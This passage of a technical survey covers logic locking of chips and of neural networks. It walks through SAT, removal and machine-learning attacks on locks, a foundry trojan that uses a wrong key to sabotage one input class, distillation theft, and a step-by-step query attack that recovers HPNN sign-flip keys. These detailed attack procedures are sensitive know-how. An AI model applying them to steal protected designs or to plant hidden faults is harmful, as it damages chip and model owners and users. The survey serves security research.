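A short counting argument shows that this problem isn't specific to SFLL. Suppose that every wrong $k$-bit key fails on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. A random query then exposes any particular wrong key with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so that key survives $q$ queries with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. There are fewer than $2^k$ wrong keys, so the expected number of survivors is at most

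$$2^k (1-\varepsilon)^q \leq 2^k e^{-\varepsilon q}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The right-hand side falls to 1 when

$$q = \frac{k \ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

For a 128-bit key and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 890 queries. Every additional 23 queries reduce the bound by a factor of ten. Even if wrong keys fail on only one input in a million, the formula gives about 89 million queries, which would take an attacker about a minute and a half at a million queries per second.

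This count leaves out computing time. After 890 answers there may be only one key left that fits them all, but the attacker still has to find it among $2^{128}$ possibilities. With AES, a couple of known input-output pairs are enough to determine a 128-bit key, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the key from them. An attacker with a working chip can collect enough answers to determine the key of any lock that does real damage, so such a lock has to make the key hard to compute from those answers. Ordinary XOR locks fail because SAT solvers can usually do this computation quickly.

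Liu (2020) proves a bound in the other direction in *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland. Liu counts the crosses in a table like the one above. Counting by column gives the average share of inputs on which a wrong key fails, and counting by row gives the average share of wrong keys that an input exposes. The two averages are equal because both counts cover the same crosses. If both are $\varepsilon$ and each query removes at most that share of the wrong keys, the attacker needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ queries.

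For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Liu's bound is only 10 queries, so it allows a damaging lock to be broken quickly but doesn't guarantee it. The counting argument gives the upper limit. Liu's bound also assumes that the attacker's queries are no better than average. In the three-bit table, it gives eight queries, but the attacker needs only seven because the solver skips the useless input 101. That assumption matters little for SARLock but a great deal for a lock in which some inputs expose far more keys than others.

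Other designers have also tried to increase the damage a wrong key does. Zhou and Zhang generalize Anti-SAT to allow many different functions in the two blocks, with an adjustable error rate, and claim that this doesn't weaken it against the SAT attack. *CAS-Lock* describes another lock with adjustable damage, along with a mirrored version meant to resist removal, although making that version harder to remove also makes it more vulnerable to the SAT attack. The number of queries can still grow exponentially if the damage increases somewhat, but the counting argument still applies to a wrong key that fails on a sizeable share of inputs.

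### Neural networks on locked chips

The trade-off is worse for chips that run neural networks. A neuron adds up many products, and one slightly wrong sum rarely changes which answer gets the highest score. A wrong key that would crash an ordinary program may therefore leave a network's accuracy almost unchanged.

Liu tested this on the multiplier of a 32-bit 80386 processor. The 80386 is an old general-purpose design rather than a neural accelerator (a chip built to run neural networks), but accelerators also mainly do multiplication. Liu locked the multiplier with SFLL in various configurations and ran AppSAT to get approximate keys. A processor simulator then corrupted the multiplier's output for each input on which the key failed. The test programs were nine general benchmarks and five image-recognition networks, ranging from LeNet on handwritten digits to CaffeNet on ImageNet photographs.

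Locks that better resisted the SAT attack did less damage when given a wrong key. Liu could visibly reduce the accuracy of the most error-tolerant programs only with locks that withstood no more than about 1,000 queries, which an attacker can complete within minutes. Liu found no configuration that was hard to attack and also did enough damage with a wrong key to be useful.

Later work tested locked accelerators and found that wrong keys can be harmful. In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider a foundry that wants to sell surplus chips with a hidden flaw. The foundry searches for a wrong key whose errors fall almost entirely on one class of input, such as one person's face in an access-control system. To find it, Xu and colleagues train the key as if it were a set of weights, rewarding errors on the chosen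 class and correct answers on everything else, while leaving the network's real weights unchanged.

On the largest accelerator tested, which ran an image network called ResNeXt29, one key cut accuracy on the chosen class by 74% and on other inputs by only 1.7% on average. A buyer who tested the chip on other classes would probably notice nothing. The attack requires the locked netlist, an activated chip and some way for the network to reach the surplus chips, but the foundry doesn't have to alter the network. The 1.7% figure also shows pirates with no interest in sabotage that a chip with a wrong key can still perform most of a network's task well.

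### Strong Anti-SAT

Liu proposes Strong Anti-SAT to get around the trade-off. The designer makes wrong keys fail on "critical" inputs rather than on more inputs. These critical inputs come from weight values that many networks share. Liu chose them by corrupting every multiplication that involved a particular value, but no others, and measuring how much accuracy the network lost.

In the simplest version, the lock divides the wrong keys equally among $m$ critical inputs. Every wrong key fails on one of these, while an ordinary input exposes very few keys. The error rate over all possible inputs is therefore still tiny, but real programs hit the errors often. For a block with $n$ input bits, Liu calculates that the SAT attack needs

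$$\frac{2^n + m}{2}$$

queries on average. With 14 bits and four critical inputs, this is about 8,200, and with 32 bits it is about 2.1 billion. The attack's actual query counts on 14-bit locks were close to the formula. When Liu raised the number of critical inputs from 4 to 32 in a 16-bit lock, SFLL became weaker but Strong Anti-SAT did not. The accuracy losses on the five networks, which Liu plots without listing exact figures, were similar for the two locks, and Liu describes both as effective.

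The query formula assumes that the solver picks distinguishing inputs at random. But if every wrong key fails on a critical input, an attacker can rule out every wrong key by querying all the critical inputs. In the 14-bit example, that takes four queries instead of 8,200. The attacker first has to identify the critical inputs, which an off-the-shelf solver is not designed to do. The attacker could start with the locked netlist, which contains the logic that recognises these inputs, or with weight values that are common in real networks, since the designer chose the inputs from those.

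The counting argument leads to the same concern, because it works for any way of drawing the queries. Suppose that every wrong 128-bit key corrupts one in a thousand of the multiplications that a real network performs. An attacker who draws queries from those multiplications needs about 89,000 of them, however rare the errors are over all possible inputs. Concentrating errors where they damage the network's output therefore also makes them easier to find for an attacker who knows the workload.

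Liu acknowledges that plain Strong Anti-SAT is vulnerable to removal, since an attacker can replace its output with 0 and recover the original circuit. A variant called Robust Strong Anti-SAT, like SFLL, flips the original circuit's output on the critical inputs, so removing the lock leaves the circuit wrong on those inputs. Liu reports that the plain version takes 2.22% more area than SFLL on average, and the robust version 1.49% more. *SubLock* (2024), which presents a competing lock, still considers overhead the main drawback of Strong Anti-SAT and reports that protecting it against removal adds further overhead.

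### Reading the key from the layout

All these query counts assume that the attacker learns about the key by querying a working chip. A foundry that makes chips for the military may never get one, and a chip with a blocked scan chain may give it no useful outputs. The foundry can instead look for traces of the lock in the circuit's structure, because design software restructures the circuit after locking, and the result around each key gate can depend on the key bit.

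*Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks that train neural networks to find these traces. One of these attacks, SnapShot, predicts each key bit directly from the gates around its key input, using networks designed by an evolutionary search. To get training examples, the attacker can lock other circuits with known keys. On 64-bit XOR locks, this method correctly predicted 57.71 to 61.56% of the key bits, not much better than guessing. The attacker can instead add more locks with known keys to the target circuit itself, so that the examples resemble the gates under attack. This raised accuracy to between 71.57 and 81.67%.

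GNNUnlock is a removal attack, which strips out the lock rather than predicting the key. It uses a graph neural network, which learns from each gate and the gates it is wired to, to label every gate as part of the lock or part of the original circuit. A second program, written for the particular lock, then corrects the labels and removes the lock. In tests on Anti-SAT, SFLL-HD (another version of SFLL) and a related lock called TTLock, with keys of 8 to 128 bits, GNNUnlock removed the lock every time. These locks were built to resist the SAT attack, and their structure makes them stand out from the surrounding circuit.

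By 2024, designers had XOR and multiplexer locks whose key bits earlier machine-learning attacks predicted with only about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. In *INSIGHT*, Mankali, Sinanoglu and Patnaik (2024) attacked seven of these locks, including TRLL and TRLL+, which Synopsys offers in its commercial design tool TestMAX. They began with a graph neural network that used the gates around each key input to predict key bits, and it got 50.52% right.

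They then used an explanation tool to see which gates and features the predictions depended on, and found that key gates with the same surroundings could have opposite key bits in the training data. An XOR gate with key bit 1 and an XNOR gate with key bit 0 both act as inverters, so the network was getting contradictory labels for gates that did the same job. Mankali and colleagues retrained it to predict whether each key gate inverts its signal or passes it unchanged. The attacker can see the gate's type and combine it with this prediction to get the key bit. Accuracy on TRLL rose to over 99%.

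It fell again, to about 70%, after design software optimised the locked circuit. Mankali and colleagues recovered some of the loss by adding an attention layer, which lets the network give more weight to some neighbouring gates than others. The table gives the final results, averaged over two key lengths.

| Lock | Key bits correct, before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| TRLL | 99.60% | 79.64% |
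| TRLL+ | 96.53% | 75.14% |
| TroMUX | 88.30% | 83.12% |
| RGLock | 79.48% | 74.78% |

The results on TestMAX are more worrying for industry. On three processors and a GPS circuit with 128-bit keys, INSIGHT recovered an average of 98.82% of the key bits for TRLL and 98.63% for TRLL+, or about 126 of 128. If at most two bits are wrong, only about 8,000 candidate keys remain, and an attacker with a few known inputs and outputs could try them all. The attack took about ten minutes on circuits averaging 123,000 gates, after 6 to 36 hours of training.

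As with locked neural networks, the attacker may not need the whole key. Mankali and colleagues locked the adders in an image-blurring circuit with a 16-bit key, and INSIGHT recovered 15 of the bits. With that key, the circuit produced an image similar to the correct one, whereas a key from an older attack, with half its bits right, ruined the image. INSIGHT does poorly where key gates are crowded together, because most of a gate's neighbours are then also locked.

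### The defenders' replies

One defense is to make the circuit's structure less informative. *HyLock* randomly replaces gates with equivalent combinations, so that circuits with the same function look different. For example, an AND gate can become an OR gate with inverters on its inputs and output. With this change, a machine-learning attack called MuxLink got an average of 90 bits of a 128-bit key right, compared with about 112 for an existing multiplexer lock. The results varied widely between circuits, with 62 bits right on one, which is no better than guessing, and 120 on another.

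In *ObfusLock*, Li, Zhao and colleagues combine this kind of disguise with a proof about queries. They start from the original circuit $C$ and build a second circuit $L$ whose output is almost always the same value. The chip contains $C \oplus L$ and a separate copy of $L$ that depends on the key. With the right key, the two copies of $L$ cancel out. To blend $C$ and $L$ together, the software builds $L$ from pieces of $C$, then rewrites the combination until no single wire carries the output of either one, because a removal attack needs such a wire. The removal attack *Valkyrie* (Limaye, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2022), according to Li and colleagues, disables two wires at a time and checks whether the result matches a working chip.

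Let $m$ be the number of input bits and $h$ the number of inputs on which $L$ gives its rarer output. Li and colleagues report an average overhead below 5% and prove that the expected number of queries in a SAT attack is at least a constant times $2^m/h$. But a wrong key can make the two copies of $L$ disagree on at most $2h$ inputs, because each copy gives its rarer output on only $h$ of them. The share of wrong outputs is therefore at most $2h/2^m$, which is small whenever the query bound is large. An accelerator with this lock could still run a network well under a wrong key unless the errors fell on inputs that the network often uses.

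The proof also covers only attacks that learn from inputs and outputs. Li and colleagues say that it seems impossible to list every structural analysis and prove that a disguise withstands them all, so they instead try to make the lock's possible locations too numerous to check. A full definition of secure locking would also have to cover any working circuit that an attacker could build from the netlist, with or without the key. Removal, bypass and multi-key attacks all produce such circuits without finding the right key, and on a neural network chip the attacker's circuit doesn't have to match the original exactly.

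## HPNN: a network trained around secret sign flips

A wrong key on a locked accelerator can corrupt many multiplications and still leave most of the network's answers right. HPNN puts the key into the network's own arithmetic instead. *Design Techniques for Enhancing Hardware-Oriented Security Using Obfuscation*, a University of Maryland dissertation, also goes from locking circuits to locking networks. It first describes a SAT-based attack on a locked many-core processor. The attack needs no activated chip, and with the approximate key it finds, the processor runs applications with almost no errors. The last part of the dissertation presents a hardware-assisted lock for neural networks, meant to let only people with trusted devices run them accurately.

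### One key bit, one row of weights

The owner of an HPNN network chooses some neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, and gives each of them a key bit. If neuron $j$ of layer $i$ has the key bit $K_{i,j}$, its pre-activation value becomes

$$z_{i,j} = (-1)^{K_{i,j}}\left(A^{(i)}_j x_{i-1} + b^{(i)}_j\right), \qquad K_{i,j} \in \{0, 1\}$$

A key bit of 1 multiplies the sum by −1, and a key bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. The result then goes through the ReLU. The owner publishes the weights $A$ and the biases $b$, but the key stays in the chip.

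Multiplying out the bracket shows how much the published file gives away:

$$(-1)^{K}(A_j x + b_j) = \left((-1)^{K}A_j\right)x + (-1)^{K}b_j$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary neuron with no lock. When the key bit is 1, its weights and bias have the opposite signs from those in the file. For example, the neuron in the first section had weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, and it computed 4 from the inputs 3 and 1. If its key bit is 1, the owner publishes weights −2 and 1 and bias 1. With the same inputs, these give −6 + 1 + 1 = −4, and the chip flips the sign to get 4.

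A thief with the file knows the size of every weight and how the signs within each row relate to one another, and lacks only one sign per protected neuron. For example, Li and colleagues locked a digit-reading network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons, and ten outputs, for a total of about 218,000 weights and biases. A 128-bit key spread evenly over the two hidden layers protects every neuron in the second and a quarter of those in the first. If each number takes up 32 bits, the thief has almost 7 million bits and is missing only the 128 bits of the key.

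A short key can be secure, since AES protects large files with 128 bits and nobody can try $2^{128}$ keys. But each HPNN key bit acts on one neuron whose weights are visible. Flipping the sign doesn't move the neuron's critical point, because $A_j x + b_j$ is zero for the same inputs whatever its sign. The key bit only decides on which side of that boundary the neuron is active.

### Training with the key in place

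The owner fixes the key before training and never changes it. Each training step runs some examples through the network with the flips switched on, measures the error $L$, and works backwards to find how each weight should change. If $\delta_j$ is the rate at which the error changes with $z_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_j} = (-1)^{K_j}\,\delta_j\,x^{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = (-1)^{K_j}\,\delta_j$$

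where $x^T$ is the list of inputs written as a row. Ordinary training uses the same formulas without the factor $(-1)^{K_j}$. The correction that passes back to earlier layers picks up the factor too, since those layers affect $z_j$ through the flipped row.

Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*, call this key-dependent backpropagation and count it against HPNN, because the owner has to modify the training software. Li and colleagues count it in HPNN's favour, because it entangles the key with the weights. But in a fully connected layer, where every neuron has its own row of weights, this special training achieves nothing that the owner couldn't do afterwards. Write $s$ for $(-1)^{K_j}$ and $B_j = sA_j$ for the row that the neuron effectively uses. With a step size of $\eta$, one training step is

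$$A_j \leftarrow A_j - \eta\, s\, \delta_j x^{T}$$

Multiplying both sides by $s$, and using $s^2 = 1$, gives

$$B_j \leftarrow B_j - \eta\, \delta_j x^{T}$$

which is an ordinary training step on $B_j$. Training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so a locked training run is just an ordinary run with some rows written down with the opposite sign. The same holds for common training methods such as Adam, which treat a weight and its negative alike. The owner could train a network with standard software, negate the chosen rows and publish the result, and the lock would be exactly as strong.

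This also means the lock shouldn't reduce accuracy for the owner. Li and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. With the right key, their digit-reading network scored 98.1% whether the key had 32, 64 or 128 bits, and an 18-layer image network called ResNet scored 95.2% with 64, 128 or 196 bits.

Convolutional layers can be an exception because many neurons share one filter. If one key bit covers the whole filter, the owner can negate the filter. If the key flips the result at some positions in the image but not others, no ordinary filter gives the same outputs, so the owner has to train with the flips in place. Even then, the file lacks only one sign for each protected neuron.

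The algebra suggests that the published weights alone can reveal the key if the owner adapted a public image network to a new task and then negated some of its rows. Adapting a network usually changes its weights only a little, so a thief could compare the published weights with the public ones and look for rows that now point the opposite way. Those rows have key bit 1. An owner using this lock should therefore start from weights that nobody else has seen.

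### What the chip has to add

HPNN's formula flips only the finished sum, so a chip doesn't need to store both a positive and a negative version of each weight. To negate a number in the usual binary format, a chip inverts all its bits and adds 1. A row of XOR gates can do the inverting when the key bit is 1, as in EPIC, with one key bit driving all the gates for a sum. Grailoo and colleagues instead describe the hardware for such a lock as a switch that selects between each weight $w_i$ and its negative $-w_i$. They conclude that this doubles the whole space of weights and adds a heavy overhead, which would be true of a chip that stored both versions. They also note that HPNN adds no clock cycles.

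The chip also needs tamper-proof memory for the key, and it has to apply the right key bit to each neuron, since accelerators reuse the same circuits for many neurons. Every chip that runs a given file needs the same key bits, so one leaked key unlocks the file for everyone. With little computation, an owner could give each customer a different key by negating a different set of rows, but all the files would contain the same network, so a thief would need to unlock only one.

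### How much damage a wrong key does

Chakraborty and colleagues tested HPNN on several network architectures and standard datasets, and report that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points. Guessing scores 10% on a ten-class task, so a network that is 90% accurate can lose only about 80 points before it does no better than chance. The largest reported drop is therefore close to the most that a lock can cause on such a task.

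The ReLU explains why one wrong bit matters. For any number $z$,

$$\max(z, 0) - \max(-z, 0) = z$$

so a wrong key bit changes the neuron's output by exactly the size of its pre-activation value. An input that should have excited the neuron strongly now produces nothing, and one that should have left it silent produces a strong signal. A random key gets about half the bits wrong, and the errors carry forward through every later layer.

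The drop in accuracy depends on how many neurons the owner protects and how well the other neurons can compensate. Wrong keys did far less harm in Li and colleagues' tests on larger networks, where a ResNet lost less than one point of accuracy even with a 196-bit key.

An attacker could still look for a key that works well enough, even if it isn't the right one. Li and colleagues report that earlier attacks of this kind reached only low accuracy on HPNN-locked networks. One used a carefully designed genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidate keys, combines them and randomly changes them.

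### The fine-tuning attack

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning attack and describe HPNN as robust against it. How much a fine-tuned model's accuracy counts against the lock depends on how accurate a new network trained from scratch on the same data would be. An attacker with 10% of the training data, for example, would have 6,000 labelled images for Fashion-MNIST or 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and could train a new network on them instead.

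Li and colleagues report that HPNN's designers found that fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computation than training from scratch. This suggests that weights with the wrong signs are a poor starting point, but it doesn't show which approach is more accurate when the attacker has little data.

Grailoo and colleagues' experiments suggest that the baseline for Fashion-MNIST could be high. They trained substitute networks on a working model's answers, and accuracy levelled off somewhere between 2,000 and 5,000 answers. A fresh network with 6,000 correct labels might therefore get most of the way to its best accuracy. With the full dataset, one of their networks reached 88.41% and a convolutional one 90.90%. A fine-tuned HPNN model could thus be accurate even if the locked weights contributed nothing. But the experiments used different networks from HPNN's and did not include CIFAR-10.

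The sign flips plausibly make fine-tuning difficult. To repair a neuron with the wrong key bit, training would have to reverse the sign of every weight in its row. Training changes weights in small steps, and on a direct path the whole row would pass through zero, where the neuron contributes nothing. Training is more likely to give the neuron a different function and adjust the other neurons to fit, which discards much of what the stolen network had learned.

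Unprotected neurons don't have this problem. When the owner protects fewer neurons, more of the original network stays intact for fine-tuning to build on, so a good result with a long key doesn't show that a short key is safe.

### Training a substitute on the chip's answers

An attacker with a working chip can ignore both the key and the locked weights. Grailoo and colleagues describe how to do this by distillation, in which the attacker feeds the chip inputs, records its predictions, and trains a new network to reproduce them. The new network doesn't need the same weights as the original, or even the same number of them. Grailoo and colleagues object that HPNN's evaluation leaves out attackers who can query a working chip.

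The attacker can use the chip's answers to label unlabeled pictures, and these answers often carry more information than a human label would. If the chip gives a picture a 70% chance of being a shirt and a 25% chance of being a coat, the attacker also learns that shirts and coats look alike.

Grailoo and colleagues used five networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or SVHN (photographed house numbers). They first tested whether hiding weights would stop distillation by hiding one layer at a time and measuring the accuracy of the attacker's copy with up to 60,000 queries. They report accuracy divided by the number of weights in the layer. The table lists approximate accuracies calculated from those figures for the last layer of the three fully connected networks.

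| Dataset | Weights hidden | Original accuracy | Attacker's accuracy (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 97.42% | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 88.41% | 84% |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 81.38% | 80% |

The attacker lost at most about four points when the whole layer was hidden. HPNN hides only signs, so it withholds even less from someone who can query the chip. Grailoo and colleagues found no way to hide enough weights to withstand distillation at a reasonable overhead.

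These tests favour the attacker, though. Someone who has 60,000 suitable, correctly labelled pictures can train a good network without the chip. Distillation is a real theft when the attacker has pictures but few labels. The number of queries is then unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since accuracy levelled off at between 5,000 and 10,000 queries on MNIST and at fewer than 2,000 on SVHN. A cloud service can count queries and refuse suspicious customers, but someone who owns the chip can query it as often as they like.

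Distillation works just as well against a network with no lock, so this weakness isn't specific to HPNN. But it limits how much protection any lock of this kind can give, because no thief will put more effort into breaking the key than training a substitute would take.

### Blurring the answers

Grailoo and colleagues propose making the chip's answers less useful to copy. A classifier's last step usually turns its raw scores $s_i$ into probabilities with a function called softmax. They shorten the binary numbers that hold the scores, which adds a small rounding error $q_i$ to each:

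$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i + q_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + q_j}}$$

Suppose three classes have scores of 4.3, 2.9 and 2.1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 74%, 18% and 8%. If the chip drops everything after the decimal point, the scores become 4, 2 and 2, and the probabilities become about 79%, 11% and 11%. The top class stays the same, but an attacker can no longer see that the second class was more likely than the third.

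Against an attacker with access to the entire dataset, this score truncation lowered the stolen model's accuracy by at least 15%, and by at least 40% for the fully connected SVHN network. Grailoo and colleagues also tried truncating the probabilities, but this turned most of them into zeros and lowered the owner's accuracy more than truncating the scores did. Of two other versions, one output only the highest probability and the other only the three highest. Stolen models were most accurate under these two versions, so Grailoo and colleagues concluded that the models could still be stolen.

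That last result is a problem for score truncation as well. Truncation is supposed to preserve the top answer, because the paying customer needs it, so an attacker can discard the blurred probabilities and use the top answer for each picture as its training label. The attacker is then in almost the same position as against a chip that outputs only its highest probability, which was one of the two weakest defences in the tests. Truncation would hinder this attack only where it changed the top answer or produced a tie. The losses of 15% and more apply to an attacker who trains on the blurred probabilities unchanged.

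Grailoo and colleagues tested the defence on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The original networks used 16 bits for scores and predictions. Truncating these values slightly reduced the logic, registers and power needed, without changing the clock speed. However, the strongest score truncation, which the paper labels 5-bit, reduced accuracy by 1 to 7%. A loss of one percentage point would raise the MNIST network's error rate from 2.58% to 3.58%. Truncation also gives worse probabilities to customers who rely on them, for example to decide when a person should check an answer.

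Truncation uses no key and does not hide the weights, so an owner who publishes the weights would still need a lock. Distillation does not use the published weights. The attacker trains a whole new network, which for Li and colleagues' digit reader would mean learning roughly 218,000 numbers, even though the published file is missing only 128 signs.

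## Recovering the HPNN key by querying a working copy

Training a substitute on the chip's outputs means learning a whole network, so querying the chip to recover only the missing signs should take much less work. Li and colleagues showed how to do this in 2024, using a chip that returns logits or probabilities. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods* (Li, 2023), a Northwestern University dissertation, describes an earlier version of the attack and some further tests.

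### Why a SAT solver doesn't fit

The SAT attack on circuits also starts from a locked copy and a working one, but its Boolean formulas describe gates. A ReLU network needs equations over real numbers plus a yes-or-no choice at every neuron. To describe $h = \max(z, 0)$ to a solver that handles both, the attacker picks a number $M$ larger than $|z|$ can ever be, adds a variable $a$ that is 0 or 1, and writes

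$$h \geq z, \quad h \geq 0, \quad h \leq z + M(1-a), \quad h \leq Ma$$

These conditions force $h = z$ when $a$ is 1 and $h = 0$ when $a$ is 0. This is called a mixed-integer linear problem, and a solver may have to search through the combinations of yes-or-no choices. The digit-reading network from the previous section has 320 hidden neurons, so the two copies needed to find a distinguishing input involve 640 such choices before the attacker has recorded any answers. Li and colleagues conclude that attacking a whole network at once is not computationally feasible, though they give no running times.

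Rounding would also complicate the attack, because two machines can give slightly different real-valued outputs even with the same key. The attacker would have to decide how large a difference rules out a key.

Li and colleagues instead recover the key bits one at a time where they can. This resembles the 2012 attack on circuits, which designers tried to stop with key gates that interfere with each other. The neurons in an HPNN layer also interfere, since they all feed the same later layers, but the attacker can often change one neuron's output while keeping the others constant.

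### Boundaries in the input space

The inputs at which a neuron's pre-activation value is zero form a boundary. In a network with two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line. In a network that takes 784-pixel images, it is a flat 783-dimensional surface. Neurons in deeper layers have bent boundaries because their inputs have already passed through other ReLUs. Together, these boundaries divide the input space into regions. Within each region, no neuron switches on or off, so the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

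The attack uses a lemma that a neuron's boundary depends on the weights and biases up to its own layer and on the key bits of earlier layers. The neuron's own key bit determines only which side of the boundary is active. Other key bits in the same or later layers don't affect the boundary because they don't change the neuron's input.

An attacker who knows the key bits of all earlier layers can therefore calculate a neuron's boundary from the published file. The attack starts at the first hidden layer, which has no earlier layers, and works forward. To find out on which side of the boundary the neuron is active, the attacker must query the chip.

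### Reading one bit

Take a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}\big((-1)^K (x_1 - 1)\big) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 + 1)$$

The attacker knows everything except the key bit $K$. The first neuron's boundary is the line $x_1 = 1$ for either value of $K$, so the attacker starts by querying the chip at the point (1, 0) on that line and a short distance to each side.

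| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output if $K = 0$ | Output if $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1.1, 0) | 1.2 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0) | 1 | 1.2 |

The key bit is 0 if the output rises when $x_1$ increases, and 1 if the output rises when $x_1$ decreases.

This example is unusually easy because $x_1$ has no effect on the second neuron. Suppose that the second neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$ instead. The output at (1, 0) is now 2, and moving $x_1$ to 1.1 gives 2.3 if $K = 0$ and 2.1 if $K = 1$. The output changes either way, so a change no longer identifies the bit. The attacker can instead raise $x_1$ by 0.1 and lower $x_2$ by 0.1, which keeps the second neuron at 2. The output is then 2.2 if $K = 0$ and 2 if $K = 1$.

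To find such a direction in a larger network, the attacker uses the fact that the network is linear within a region. Before any flips in layer $i$, the values of all its neurons are

$$z_i = \hat{A}^{(i)} x + \hat{b}^{(i)}$$

where $x$ is the network's input. The attacker gets $\hat{A}^{(i)}$ by multiplying the weight matrices of the layers up to $i$, using the signs already recovered and replacing the rows of inactive neurons in earlier layers with zeros. A direction $v$ that moves only neuron $j$ satisfies

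$$\hat{A}^{(i)} v = e_j$$

where $e_j$ is a list with 1 in position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. In the modified example, the rows of $\hat{A}$ are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the solution is $v = (1, -1)$. The other neurons in the layer may have unknown signs, but this doesn't matter because their values don't change.

The full procedure for one key bit is as follows.

1. The attacker draws a random straight line through the input space and calculates the target neuron's pre-activation value at points along it. When two neighbouring points give opposite signs, the boundary lies between them. The attacker keeps halving the gap until the value is close enough to zero, which gives a critical point $x^\circ$.
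2. The attacker runs the published network at $x^\circ$, notes which neurons in the earlier layers are active, and calculates $\hat{A}^{(i)}$.
3. The attacker solves for the direction $v$ with least squares, a standard routine for systems of linear equations.
4. The attacker queries the chip at $x^\circ$, at $x^\circ + \epsilon v$ and at $x^\circ - \epsilon v$, where $\epsilon$ is small enough that no other neuron switches on or off.
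5. If the output changes on the plus side, the key bit is 0. If it changes on the minus side, the key bit is 1. If neither side changes, the attacker starts again from another critical point.

Only step 4 uses the chip, so each bit takes three queries if the first attempt works. The binary search in step 1 runs on the attacker's own copy. Narrowing a gap of length 1 to a millionth takes 20 halvings, which require almost no computation.

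The output can stay the same on both sides if later layers block the signal. Li and colleagues show that a change can reach the output if an unbroken path of active neurons connects the target to the output. Most neurons feed many others, so some path is usually open. Contributions along two paths could cancel exactly, but this is very unlikely with real-valued weights.

### When no direction moves one neuron alone

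Step 3 can fail because the equation may have no solution. If a layer has three neurons but receives only two numbers, an attacker can't change each neuron's value independently. The same problem arises whenever an earlier layer or the input is narrower than the target layer. Li and colleagues call such a network expansive.

Inactive neurons make this more common because they block small changes. In a network with random weights, about half the neurons in each layer are inactive on a given input. LeNet's last two hidden layers normally have 120 and 84 neurons. If half of the 120 are inactive, at most 60 independent changes get through, which is too few to control 84 neurons. In Li's tests, the procedure recovered every key bit in the first of these layers but not in the second.

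*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) measured the loss of control in a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. On random inputs, an average of 127 independent directions remained after the first layer, 80 after the second, and 68 from the fourth layer on. The number didn't keep halving because each layer mixes its inputs before the ReLUs block some of them, but 68 directions are far too few to isolate one neuron out of 256.

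### Learning the remaining bits

Li and colleagues use training to recover the bits that the exact procedure can't. They replace each unknown flip with multiplication by a number $K'$ between −1 and 1, where 1 means no flip and −1 means a flip. They then query the chip on random inputs and adjust the $K'$ values until the published network's outputs match the chip's as closely as possible. The weights and the bits already recovered stay fixed, so they have far fewer numbers to learn than in ordinary training. After training, they read a positive $K'$ as a key bit of 0 and a negative one as 1. The bit is fairly certain if $K'$ is 0.9, but close to a guess if it is 0.1.

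Some of these answers may be wrong, and one wrong bit would put the next layer's boundaries in the wrong places. Li and colleagues therefore calculate where those boundaries should be if the recovered bits are right, and check whether the chip's output bends there.

For example, suppose we add a second-layer neuron to the first small network above, and it computes $h_1 + h_2 - 2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the two hidden neurons. When $x_2$ is 0, $h_2$ is 1, so the new neuron's boundary lies where $h_1 = 1$, which is at $x_1 = 2$ if $K = 0$ and at $x_1 = 0$ if $K = 1$. An attacker who believes that $K = 0$ can test this by querying several points close to (2, 0). If $K$ is 0, the answers don't fit on one flat surface, because the second-layer neuron switches on there. If $K$ is 1, that neuron is inactive all around (2, 0), so the answers fit on a flat surface and the attacker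 rejects the guess. The attacker doesn't need the second-layer neuron's own key bit, because it doesn't affect where the bend is.

The attacker repeats the check for every neuron in the next layer and accepts the recovered bits if most of the expected bends appear. This check doesn't work for the last hidden layer, because the output layer after it has no ReLUs and so no boundaries. But by then the attacker has a complete key and can compare the two networks' outputs directly.

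If the bits fail the test, the attacker flips them one at a time, beginning with the least certain, and tests again after each change. If no single flip works, the attacker tries pairs, then groups of three, and so on. For 64 uncertain bits, there are 64 single flips, 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three.

### What the termination theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that the attack always ends and always returns a correct key. It ends because each failed test eliminates one combination of the layer's key bits. A layer with $|K_i|$ key bits has only $2^{|K_i|}$ combinations, so the attack runs at most that many tests per layer.

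The same argument would apply to an attacker who just tried every combination of key bits in each layer. The theorem shows that the work adds up from layer to layer instead of multiplying, but not that the attack is practical, because the bound for a layer with 64 key bits is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ tests. If an owner spread 196 key bits evenly over 16 layers, each layer would have about 12, and an attacker could feasibly try all 4,096 combinations in each. If the owner put all 196 bits in one wide layer, the bound would be $2^{196}$ tests.

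Li gives a more optimistic estimate for the average case, in which the number of queries grows in proportion to

$$|K| + |K|^{c|K|}$$

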